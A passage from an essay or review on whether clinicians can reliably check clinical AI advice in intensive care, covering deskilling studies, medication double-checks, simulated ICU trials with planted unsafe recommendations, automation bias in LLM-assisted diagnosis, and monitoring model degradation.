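However, hospitals have some control over alarm load. Duke's Sepsis Watch team limited how many alerts one nurse would get and gave her the job of following them up. A hospital that adds a sepsis alert to a bedside nurse's ordinary work gets a much weaker check, even if it uses the same model and describes the arrangement in the same words.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who can no longer do a task without the tool is in a poor position to judge the tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the researchers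 could compare how well doctors did without AI before and after they began using it.

The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

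The study was observational, and the centres became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

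The study's results on days with AI also suggest caution. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, which was also lower than before they had the software, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so if the doctors had lost only their ability to work without it, detection with AI should have been at least as high as before. A change in patients or workload would explain a fall on days with and without AI, but a general decline in the doctors' attention might also explain it. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed almost the same.

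Three months is a short time to lose a skill, especially for these doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would still weaken the clinician's check, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. Other colonoscopy research points in the opposite direction. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study's results as reassuring.

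The ICU also differs greatly from colonoscopy, where polyp software takes over part of a visual search. A sepsis alert does not examine the patient, and intensive care doctors see sepsis often enough to stay in practice. Their habit of suspecting sepsis before an alert appears is more likely to fade. Losing it would be dangerous because patients the model misses depend on someone suspecting sepsis unprompted.

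### Two nurses and one dose

For decades, hospitals have often required a second nurse to verify the patient, the drug and the dose before a high-risk drug such as insulin or chemotherapy is given. This is probably the closest long-standing practice to a clinician's review of AI advice, and the evidence that it works is weak.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies. Only one high-quality study found fewer errors with double-checking, and none of the 13 found less harm to patients. However, ten of the studies were of fair or poor quality, and only seven tested for a link between double-checking and errors, according to NursingCenter's *A Literature Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019).

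*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is a 29% reduction, but nurses would have to double-check nearly 1,200 doses to prevent one error. The study's researchers questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically.

Koyama and colleagues could not determine from their review whether double-checks work, because the term covers two procedures. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer, and the two compare results. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the answer, for example by saying "this is five milligrams, isn't it?", and the second nurse looks for confirmation. Most of the comparative studies in the review did not define independent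 checking or measure how often nurses did it.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, did measure it. Observers at a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how each check took place. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

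| What nurses did when a double-check was mandatory | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete double-check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Where double-checks were mandatory, nurses almost always did them, but the second nurse nearly always knew the first nurse's answer. The odds of an error were only 11% lower with a full double-check than without one, a difference that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 21% higher). Only 231 doses went without a full double-check, so the study could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Only 36 doses were checked independently, far too few to show whether independent checks work.

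The result was better when double-checking was optional. Nurses chose to double-check about a quarter of those doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. A nurse who asks for a second opinion because she has a doubt may get more useful attention from her colleague than one who is following a rule. But more careful nurses may also ask for more checks, in which case the check itself may have contributed little.

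Double-checks are also time-consuming. Each one took an average of 6.4 minutes. If this figure and the older estimate of nearly 1,200 checks per prevented error held in the same hospital, nurses would spend about 124 hours on double-checks to prevent one error. This is only a rough estimate because the studies come from different hospitals and periods, but a hospital considering whether clinicians should review every AI output should make a similar calculation.

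Checking is harder still in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that nurses could have intercepted at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not recognise the error. In the other 15, they apparently did not check that step. More training in dose calculation might help nurses recognise errors, but a checklist seems a better remedy for skipped steps.

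Some evidence from intensive care is more favourable to double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that patients missed doses in 11 of 260 prescriptions that staff had double-checked, and that double-checking reduced the risk of missed doses by 30%. The finding was observational. A missed dose may also be easier to notice than a wrong one, because the second nurse only has to see that nothing was given.

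A clinician who reviews AI output normally performs a primed check, because she reads the recommendation before forming her own judgment. Toronto's silent trial is an exception because the evaluator records her own estimate first. The drug studies involve two people rather than a person and a machine, so they cannot show how many AI errors a primed clinician would miss. They do show that near-perfect compliance with a checking rule is weak evidence that the check helps. Likewise, an electronic record of a clinician's approval does not show how carefully she read the recommendation.

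### What the critics would do instead

Most critics want to stop treating the clinician's check as proof that a system is safe. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the proposals of W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan. He wants regulators to evaluate AI systems with minimal oversight by clinicians, as if the systems were going to be used where there is little medical expertise. Experts would later audit random samples of the systems' output. As long as clinicians remain involved, hospitals should give them clear, limited roles and enough training and support to perform those roles.

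Green would also require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review and approve the justification. Under the same rule, a hospital would have to measure how many of an ICU model's errors its own doctors catch before it counted their review as a safeguard. Testing before installation would have exposed a model that was poor from the start, like the original Epic model at Michigan. It does not protect against later degradation, so Price's audits matter more than his initial tests for catching a model that gets worse.

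Another proposal is to give the AI system and the clinician separate tasks, as Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued for radiology in *Beyond Assistance* (2025). Software could read some scans by itself while radiologists read others, or the two could handle successive stages of the work. In an ICU, a model might decide when a stable patient needs a routine blood test, while doctors alone decide on drugs to support blood pressure. Responsibilities would be clear, and clinicians would not spend the day approving advice that is nearly always right. But no clinician would check the model's work, so degradation could go unnoticed unless an automatic monitor or an audit detected it. Doctors would also lose practice in the tasks they would have to take back if the hospital withdrew the model.

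*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* proposes a smaller change, in which people review only the cases most likely to need it. This saves reviewers' time and attention, and it may be the only practical option when a system produces thousands of outputs a day. But it works only if the software selects the right cases. If it selects them by the model's own uncertainty, it will miss those where the model is confidently wrong, so a hospital would still need to review some cases at random.

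The most radical critics expect the clinician's corrections to make the AI's results worse. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay from August 2026 by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, a doctor's attempts to correct it are likely to make it less accurate. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the essay's main evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. The meta-analysis found that combining a person with AI lowered performance when the AI was better alone and improved it when the person was better alone.

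Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, as it acknowledges, and two of its authors have financial interests in AI companies. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, adds another reason for doubt by citing a trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The essay's central claim also applies only if the AI is consistently superior. A degraded model may no longer be superior, and if the hospital has already removed the doctor because the model used to be better, she won't be there to notice.

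### The defenders' reply

Insisting that doctors must stay in charge, as some defenders of the clinician's check do, doesn't answer the evidence that the check can fail. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, is expressing a view about what medicine should be when he says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people.

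A better reply is that most of that evidence concerns badly designed checks. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States makes this argument about medication checks. It accepts that there are few good studies but still recommends independent double-checks if hospitals use them judiciously. Westbrook's findings partly support this argument, because the checking rule produced only 36 independent checks in 3,563 doses and so barely tested independent checking.

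Defenders also point to aviation. AHRQ describes how autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s turned pilots into supervisors and at first led to missed warnings, excessive trust and loss of manual skill. The industry reduced these problems with more transparent systems, clearer accountability and better training. Ophthalmology Times reports a proposal, also drawn from flight safety, that hospitals test how clinicians perform without AI and require a minimum amount of unaided practice. An ICU could do this without risk to patients by switching off a sepsis alert for part of a simulation exercise.

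Alternatively, a doctor could assess the patient first, and the software could then point out anything she might have missed. Participants interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* wanted AI to look for errors in clinicians' work, so that people would not have to monitor the AI constantly. The doctor's first judgement would be independent of the model's, and she would keep practising the skill. This takes more of her time than approving a recommendation, so it suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine ones.

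Such remedies also need testing. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and question their first conclusion, might limit the loss of skill. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. The trial did not involve AI, but it shows that a sensible way of making people more careful may not work.

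Defenders also argue that without the clinician's check, a hospital would have only the automatic check, which cannot use unrecorded information and may take months to confirm a change in accuracy. At Michigan in April 2020, nurses' complaints led to the pause. Critics such as Price could accept this and still refuse to count the clinician's review as proof of safety. A hospital could let clinicians override the AI but install only systems that would be acceptable even if clinicians caught none of their errors. Any errors they caught would then be a bonus, provided they did not reject more correct advice than wrong advice.

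## Do clinicians recognise wrong advice?

To test whether clinicians reject wrong advice more often than correct advice, researchers have to show them both and count how many of each they reject. Few experiments have done this with intensive care doctors. The one that most closely resembled a real ICU had the most encouraging result, but it also used the most obvious errors.

### Dangerous doses in a simulated ICU

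Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis. A mannequin stood in for the patient, with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the bedside nurse. The doctor assessed the patient and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), before a screen displayed the AI's recommendation. The doctor could then change the prescription or ask for a senior opinion. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

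The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. They made the unsafe ones extreme; one was to dramatically increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. This would have forced a failing heart to pump against more resistance.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. They let 13 unsafe recommendations through, but asked for a senior opinion on seven of them. Counting these requests, doctors stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe recommendations, although the increase from 83% was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

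In their summary, Festor and colleagues compare this 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations. The comparison overstates how well the doctors distinguished unsafe advice from safe advice, because the 92% includes requests for help and the 29% does not. Doctors also asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe advice is between 36% and 65%. In the simulation, they could ask without disturbing anyone, whereas a junior doctor on a night shift may hesitate to wake a consultant about every third recommendation. No senior doctor reviewed the escalated cases, and the researchers assumed that one would have rejected the unsafe doses.

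For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the "nurse" then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, had decided to stop the unsafe dose but were then persuaded to accept it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice, but they show that a colleague who trusts the system can persuade a doctor to reverse a correct override.

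Rejecting a recommendation also does not mean ignoring it. Festor and colleagues measured the AI's influence on each dose like this:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor first prescribes 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, the AI recommends 0.60, and she settles on 0.18. She has rejected the recommendation, but she has moved 0.08 of the 0.50 between her first dose and the AI's, so its influence is 0.16. In the experiment, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But unsafe doses were further from what doctors had prescribed, so they could move the final dose further. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 on average after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Somewhat reassuringly, the doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most also tended to ask for a second opinion.

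Eye-tracking glasses produced usable recordings for half of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. They did not look at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more often than after safe advice, so they apparently noticed that something was wrong without trying to find out why. Noticing a problem is enough to protect the patient being treated, but it is less useful for detecting degradation, because a committee told only that a doctor disliked a dose has little to investigate.

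### When unsafe advice is rare

A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, a higher rate than any hospital would knowingly accept. Suppose that 10 recommendations in 1,000 are unsafe and doctors stop the same shares of safe and unsafe recommendations as in the simulation. They would stop about eight of the 10 unsafe recommendations and about 287 of the 990 safe ones, so only about one in 36 of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe.

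Those 287 decisions are not necessarily mistakes, because more than one dose can be reasonable for a patient with sepsis. The doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely even though they all had the same information. A doctor who stops a safe dose will usually give another safe dose. At these rates, the check does more good than harm if one unsafe dose is at least 35 times as harmful as stopping a safe one. That is plausible for a vasopressor overdose, but less plausible if the model's ordinary advice is better than the doctor's, because each of the 287 patients then loses a small benefit.

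The table repeats the calculation for a system that has degraded.

| Unsafe recommendations per 1,000 | Unsafe ones stopped | Safe ones stopped | Unsafe share of all those stopped | Unsafe ones let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 287 | 3% | 2 |
| 100 | 83 | 261 | 24% | 17 |
| 200 | 166 | 232 | 42% | 34 |

The doctors' check becomes more valuable as the system gets worse, but the decline is hard to detect from their override rate. When unsafe recommendations become ten times as common, doctors override 34% of all recommendations, up from 30%. In both cases, most of the recommendations they override are safe.

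The calculation also assumes that doctors would be as alert when one recommendation in 100 is unsafe as they were when one in three was. Research on automation complacency suggests this is unlikely. Less alert doctors might also stop fewer safe recommendations, so the real figures could be lower in both columns.

### Weak advice in difficult cases

Most bad advice is probably less extreme than the advice in Festor's study. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined the weak recommendations of an actual model. The model finds the 100 past cases most similar to the current patient, groups them by which of 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors they received, and recommends the combination after which the fewest patients died.

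In the records of 6,928 patients not used to train the model, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had given. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, so the model seemed least reliable where a doctor would most want help.

The researchers then recruited 228 American critical care physicians for an online experiment. Each physician chose treatments for four to six complex cases drawn from real patients, with 14 to 16 options per case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every option without seeing the model's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case. Each physician decided one case without advice. For the others, the researchers randomly assigned the physician to one of three kinds of advice:

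| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice produced results significantly different from no advice. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077), and it led to significantly better results than the list of options to avoid. Physicians who saw a single recommendation made far better choices than the ones recommended (last column), and despite the poor advice they did no worse than physicians working alone.

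They achieved this while still using the model's advice. They chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Some physicians therefore followed poor advice, but others chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation, for example by accepting its plan for fluids and changing its plan for vasopressors. The share of these neighbouring choices rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good, mostly because more physicians adopted the recommendation itself. The rise was not significant alone (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was. When the advice was poor, neighbouring choices were also much more likely to be optimal than choices further away.

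One case was a woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53, who had already received a litre of fluid and had faint crackles in her lungs. The share of physicians choosing a conditional plan involving a vasopressor rose by 24 percentage points after they saw the model's single recommendation. The model could not have recommended that plan because none of its 12 treatments was conditional. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think the recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient. A few physicians described doing so, and one felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision.

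The researchers had expected lists to work better, since a list leaves the physician more room to think and is more likely to contain a good option. But physicians tended to pick a listed option whether the list was good or bad. When the listed options were poor, physicians chose one of them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% for the same options without advice. This is close to a textbook case of automation bias. Some physicians also found it frustrating to receive opposing suggestions with similar confidence. Comparing the options may have taken their attention away from the patient.

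Lists of options to avoid failed for a different reason. They changed physicians' choices mainly when the warnings were wrong. Sound warnings concerned treatments that physicians rarely chose anyway (5.2% of decisions without advice and 5.0% with it). But when the lists wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments in only 4.1% of decisions, down from 15.5% without advice.

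The account of adaptation needs some caution because the researchers added that analysis after collecting the data, and it rests on only six cases. "Optimal" also means only that the experts preferred an option, and they discussed nearly a third of the options because their first ratings differed widely. But the main comparison was randomised, and it exposes a weakness in any study that counts only accepted and rejected advice. If a hospital logs an adapted recommendation as an override, it will miss both the error the physician corrected and the help the model gave.

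### Explanations as a safeguard

An explanation might help a doctor recognise bad advice by showing that the model has relied on the wrong information. Doctors in the Imperial College simulation saw four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation. The first showed how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives, and the second gave the predicted change in the risk of death. The third listed the five most influential measurements, and the fourth listed the three most influential past cases.

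*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data. It found no clear increase in attention to the AI's explanations when the advice was unsafe. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more.

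This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. Doctors looked at each explanation about a quarter more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 94 times, compared with 75 when it was safe), but the study was too small to distinguish this increase from chance. The unsafe doses were also so extreme that doctors probably didn't need an explanation to reject them. A fairer test would use errors that look reasonable until the doctor sees what the model relied on.

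In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, a common reason for admission to an ICU. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some clinicians saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw a chest X-ray highlighting the areas that had influenced the model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that tended to diagnose heart failure in patients with obesity.

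Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Explanations reduced the loss by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. A highlighted area of the X-ray that is unrelated to the heart should be a warning, but the clinician has to know what a sensible highlight would look like and suspect that the model could be biased.

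Morey and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, found a similar pattern among nurses. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge, in ten past cases, whether the patient was heading for an emergency. They tested AI recommendations and explanations, separately and together. With every version, participants did better when the AI was most accurate and worse when it was most misleading. Almost all the participants were students, so the result is weak evidence about experienced ICU nurses. It still makes it hard to argue that adding an explanation lets users safely check a recommendation.

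### Subtle errors from a language model

A nurse or a simple rule can notice a dose far outside the usual range, but a wrong diagnosis in fluent prose has no such marker. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied such errors outside intensive care. The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT.

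Half of the doctors had access to correct recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. The trial's registration, as reproduced by MedPath, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the cases appeared in random order so that doctors could not guess from the sequence which recommendations were wrong.

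Blinded reviewers gave the doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% when half of the advice was wrong, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% when half of the advice was wrong.

These averages cover all six cases, but the group that received errors got correct advice in three of them. If doctors in that group did as well on those three as the other group did, they named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never read the errors, and the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

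Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor would presumably also do worse after reading a wrong laboratory result or a mistaken opinion from a respected colleague. On this view, the trial shows that errors can mislead doctors, but not that doctors trust machines too much.

The trial's design supports the objection. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group without advice. Part of the 14-point difference could therefore come from the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. The trial also did not measure the doctors' judgement without advice, so it cannot show that they gave up a better answer to follow the machine's. A group that received the same wrong text under a colleague's name would have tested the reply directly.

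The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since the patient's diagnosis is wrong either way. If doctors trust machines too much, better training about AI might help, though 20 hours of it did not prevent the losses here. If any plausible error misleads them, whatever its source, it would be better to catch the error before the doctor reads it, or at least mark it as doubtful.

### Three models rate the advice

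Two of the researchers later tested the second remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. As before, the doctors assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation.

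The rating was the average confidence of three language models, which Lahore University of Management Sciences lists in the trial's registration as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Since the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, only two of the three models came from other developers. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident.

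Averaging the models' ratings can hide a single low rating, the one a doctor would most want to see. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 85% and 60% average 80%, so the light is red. But ratings of 100%, 100% and 75% average nearly 92%, so the light is orange, even though the 75% rating indicates serious doubt.

Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than doctors who had the same cases and advice without them. This trial is the most direct test so far of an automatic check that supports a clinician's. The result is promising, and it fits the idea that doctors miss errors partly because they don't know which recommendations to check closely.

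The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the ratings. The group that saw them also saw a reminder that ChatGPT is fallible, which alone may have made them more careful. Separating the two effects would take four groups: reminder only, ratings only, both and neither. The 7.6-point gain is also an average over flawed and correct advice, so it combines the benefit of a red light on a wrong recommendation with the harm of one that could lead the doctor to reject a correct recommendation.

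Planted errors may also be easier for the raters to catch than natural ones. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's text, so even GPT-5.1 was judging text it might not have written. If a model makes a mistake the other models would also make, all three could rate it with high confidence and the light could turn green. The doctor would then have more reason to trust the error than if she had seen no light.

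### Why the results differ

Doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses at Imperial College, improved on weak advice in the American experiment, and performed worse when given wrong diagnoses in Pakistan. The experiments posed different problems, so these results conflict less than they appear to.

| | Wrong advice | Own decision first? | Time per case | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme doses | Yes | About 5 minutes | Safe advice |
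| Sivaraman and colleagues | A real model's weak recommendations | No | Under 2 minutes | No advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | Subtle planted errors | Not required | Up to 12.5 minutes | Correct advice |

The size of the error is probably the main explanation. In the eye-tracking data, doctors' first vasopressor doses were on average 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the group's average. After they had seen an unsafe recommendation, their final doses were still 0.30 away from the recommended dose. The unsafe doses were several times further out than ordinary disagreement between doctors. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped. An automatic dose limit would also catch many errors of this size, so the experiment gives the least information about the errors such a limit would miss, which are the ones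 a hospital most needs a clinician to catch.

A doctor who has already decided on a dose can compare it with the AI's, but one who reads the advice first has to work out what she would have thought without it. Deciding first may well have helped the doctors at Imperial College, but neither ICU experiment varied the order, so this is a guess. The AI still influenced them, and they changed their prescriptions after seeing its advice in 46% of cases. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built this principle into a diagnostic system and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assess the case independently, and the AI then synthesises the two assessments. This preserves a record of what the clinician thought before the AI could influence her.

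Time seems to matter less than one might expect. The doctors in Pakistan had the most time per case and still missed many errors, while the American physicians typically took less than two minutes and did no worse with weak advice than without any. However, nobody in these experiments was interrupted or had another deteriorating patient to attend to, and Festor and colleagues say that a simulation cannot fully reproduce those competing demands. Constant interruptions could stop a doctor from noticing even an obvious error, although extra time may not help much if she doesn't suspect one.

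Expertise probably helps, though the evidence is indirect. More than 90% of the physicians in Sivaraman's experiment had worked in intensive care for at least five years, and they chose among treatments they use every week. By contrast, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) found that 185 second-year medical students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence. In the Imperial College experiment, however, junior and senior doctors stopped similar shares of unsafe advice. Juniors asked for a second opinion after 70% of recommendations, compared with 28% for seniors. A junior doctor who knows when to ask for help may be as good a check as a senior who decides alone, provided a colleague is available.

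The apparent harm from wrong advice also depends on the comparison. Advice that is sometimes wrong looks harmful next to advice that is always right, which no available system provides, but may look harmless next to no advice. Jabbour and colleagues compared biased predictions with no AI and found harm, so the reassuring result from the American experiment does not hold everywhere. The American experiment used ICU specialists and treatments on a scale, where a doctor can move one step away from a bad recommendation. Diagnosis offers no such intermediate option, so if the model diagnoses heart failure in a patient with pneumonia, the doctor either notices the error or misses it.

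### What would settle the question

A better experiment would test doctors on errors that a model actually makes, at a realistic rate. A hospital could collect these errors in a silent trial like Toronto's, using outcomes and expert review to identify the wrong recommendations. Researchers could then replay the cases to ICU doctors in a simulator, mixed with many cases in which the model was right, without exposing real patients to advice known to be dangerous.

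The researchers would randomly assign doctors to work without advice, see the advice before deciding, decide before seeing it, or see it with an automatic warning. The experiment should report the shares of wrong and correct advice that doctors reject, and the quality of their final decisions. It should also include phone calls, alarms and a second patient, because a check that works only without distractions is of limited use in an ICU.

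The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, doctors have to review 5,000 to see 100 wrong ones, and even then an estimate of 83% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Split among 40 doctors, that is 125 cases each, or more than ten hours in the simulator at five minutes a case. The hospital would need another 40 doctors for each additional group. Researchers could reduce the time by making errors more common, but the doctors would then learn to expect them.

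The same experiment could test degradation by raising the error rate partway through without telling anyone. If doctors who had seen hundreds of good recommendations began to stop more of the bad ones within a shift or two, hospitals would have a reason to rely on them as a safeguard. If they did not, the Imperial College simulation's estimate of 83% would apply only to doctors who were already watching for errors.

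## Can degradation be detected in time?

A warning that a model has got worse gives doctors more reason to look for errors, but the hospital must first detect the decline. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two aims of monitoring. One is to estimate how far a model's performance has moved from its validated level. The other is to limit how many patients a faulty model affects. For the second aim, an early alarm of uncertain cause may be more useful than an exact measurement a year later.

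### Four systems in routine use

The best recent field evidence on timing comes from Kopanitsa's study, published in July 2026, which covers 18 to 24 months of routine use of four systems, none of them in an ICU. System A predicted whether ward patients would move to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. The first three columns of figures give the value at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

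| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept | Wait for an outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (deterioration) | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 | 1–3 days |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 | 3–14 days |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 | 2–8 weeks |
| D (scans) | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 | 7–30 days |

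In Systems A and B, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, a drop that could be due to chance, while the calibration slope was already clearly below 1. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would have had little reason to act for half a year. In System D, however, the AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the slope was still statistically compatible with 1. Calibration is therefore often, but not always, the earlier sign, and a hospital should track both.

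If Kopanitsa estimated the intercept in the usual way, with the slope fixed at 1, System A's last intercept means that the real odds of a transfer were on average about 30% lower than predicted. Transfers stayed about as common, following 8.7% to 9.1% of predictions. The predicted risks had apparently risen while the patients' real risk had not, which would fit a fault in the data that reached the model.

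Missing and late inputs became more common. In Systems A and B, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. When missing inputs in System A rose by one standard deviation, its calibration slope was lower by 0.42 standard deviations. The corresponding figure for a change in patient demographics was 0.05, which could be chance. The gaps were visible at the moment of prediction, whereas outcome labels took days or weeks to arrive. Kopanitsa also compared changes in missing and late inputs with later performance, and found that the inputs deteriorated before calibration or alongside it.

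Nobody set an alarm threshold in advance, so this is an early warning only in hindsight, and the study cannot show how many weeks' notice a hospital would have had or how many false alarms. Each system had at most 24 monthly measurements, and two measures that both worsen steadily after launch will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The main pooled analysis adjusted for time, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The study also covered only one organisation and did not measure whether any patients were harmed.

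### Too few deaths to measure a decline

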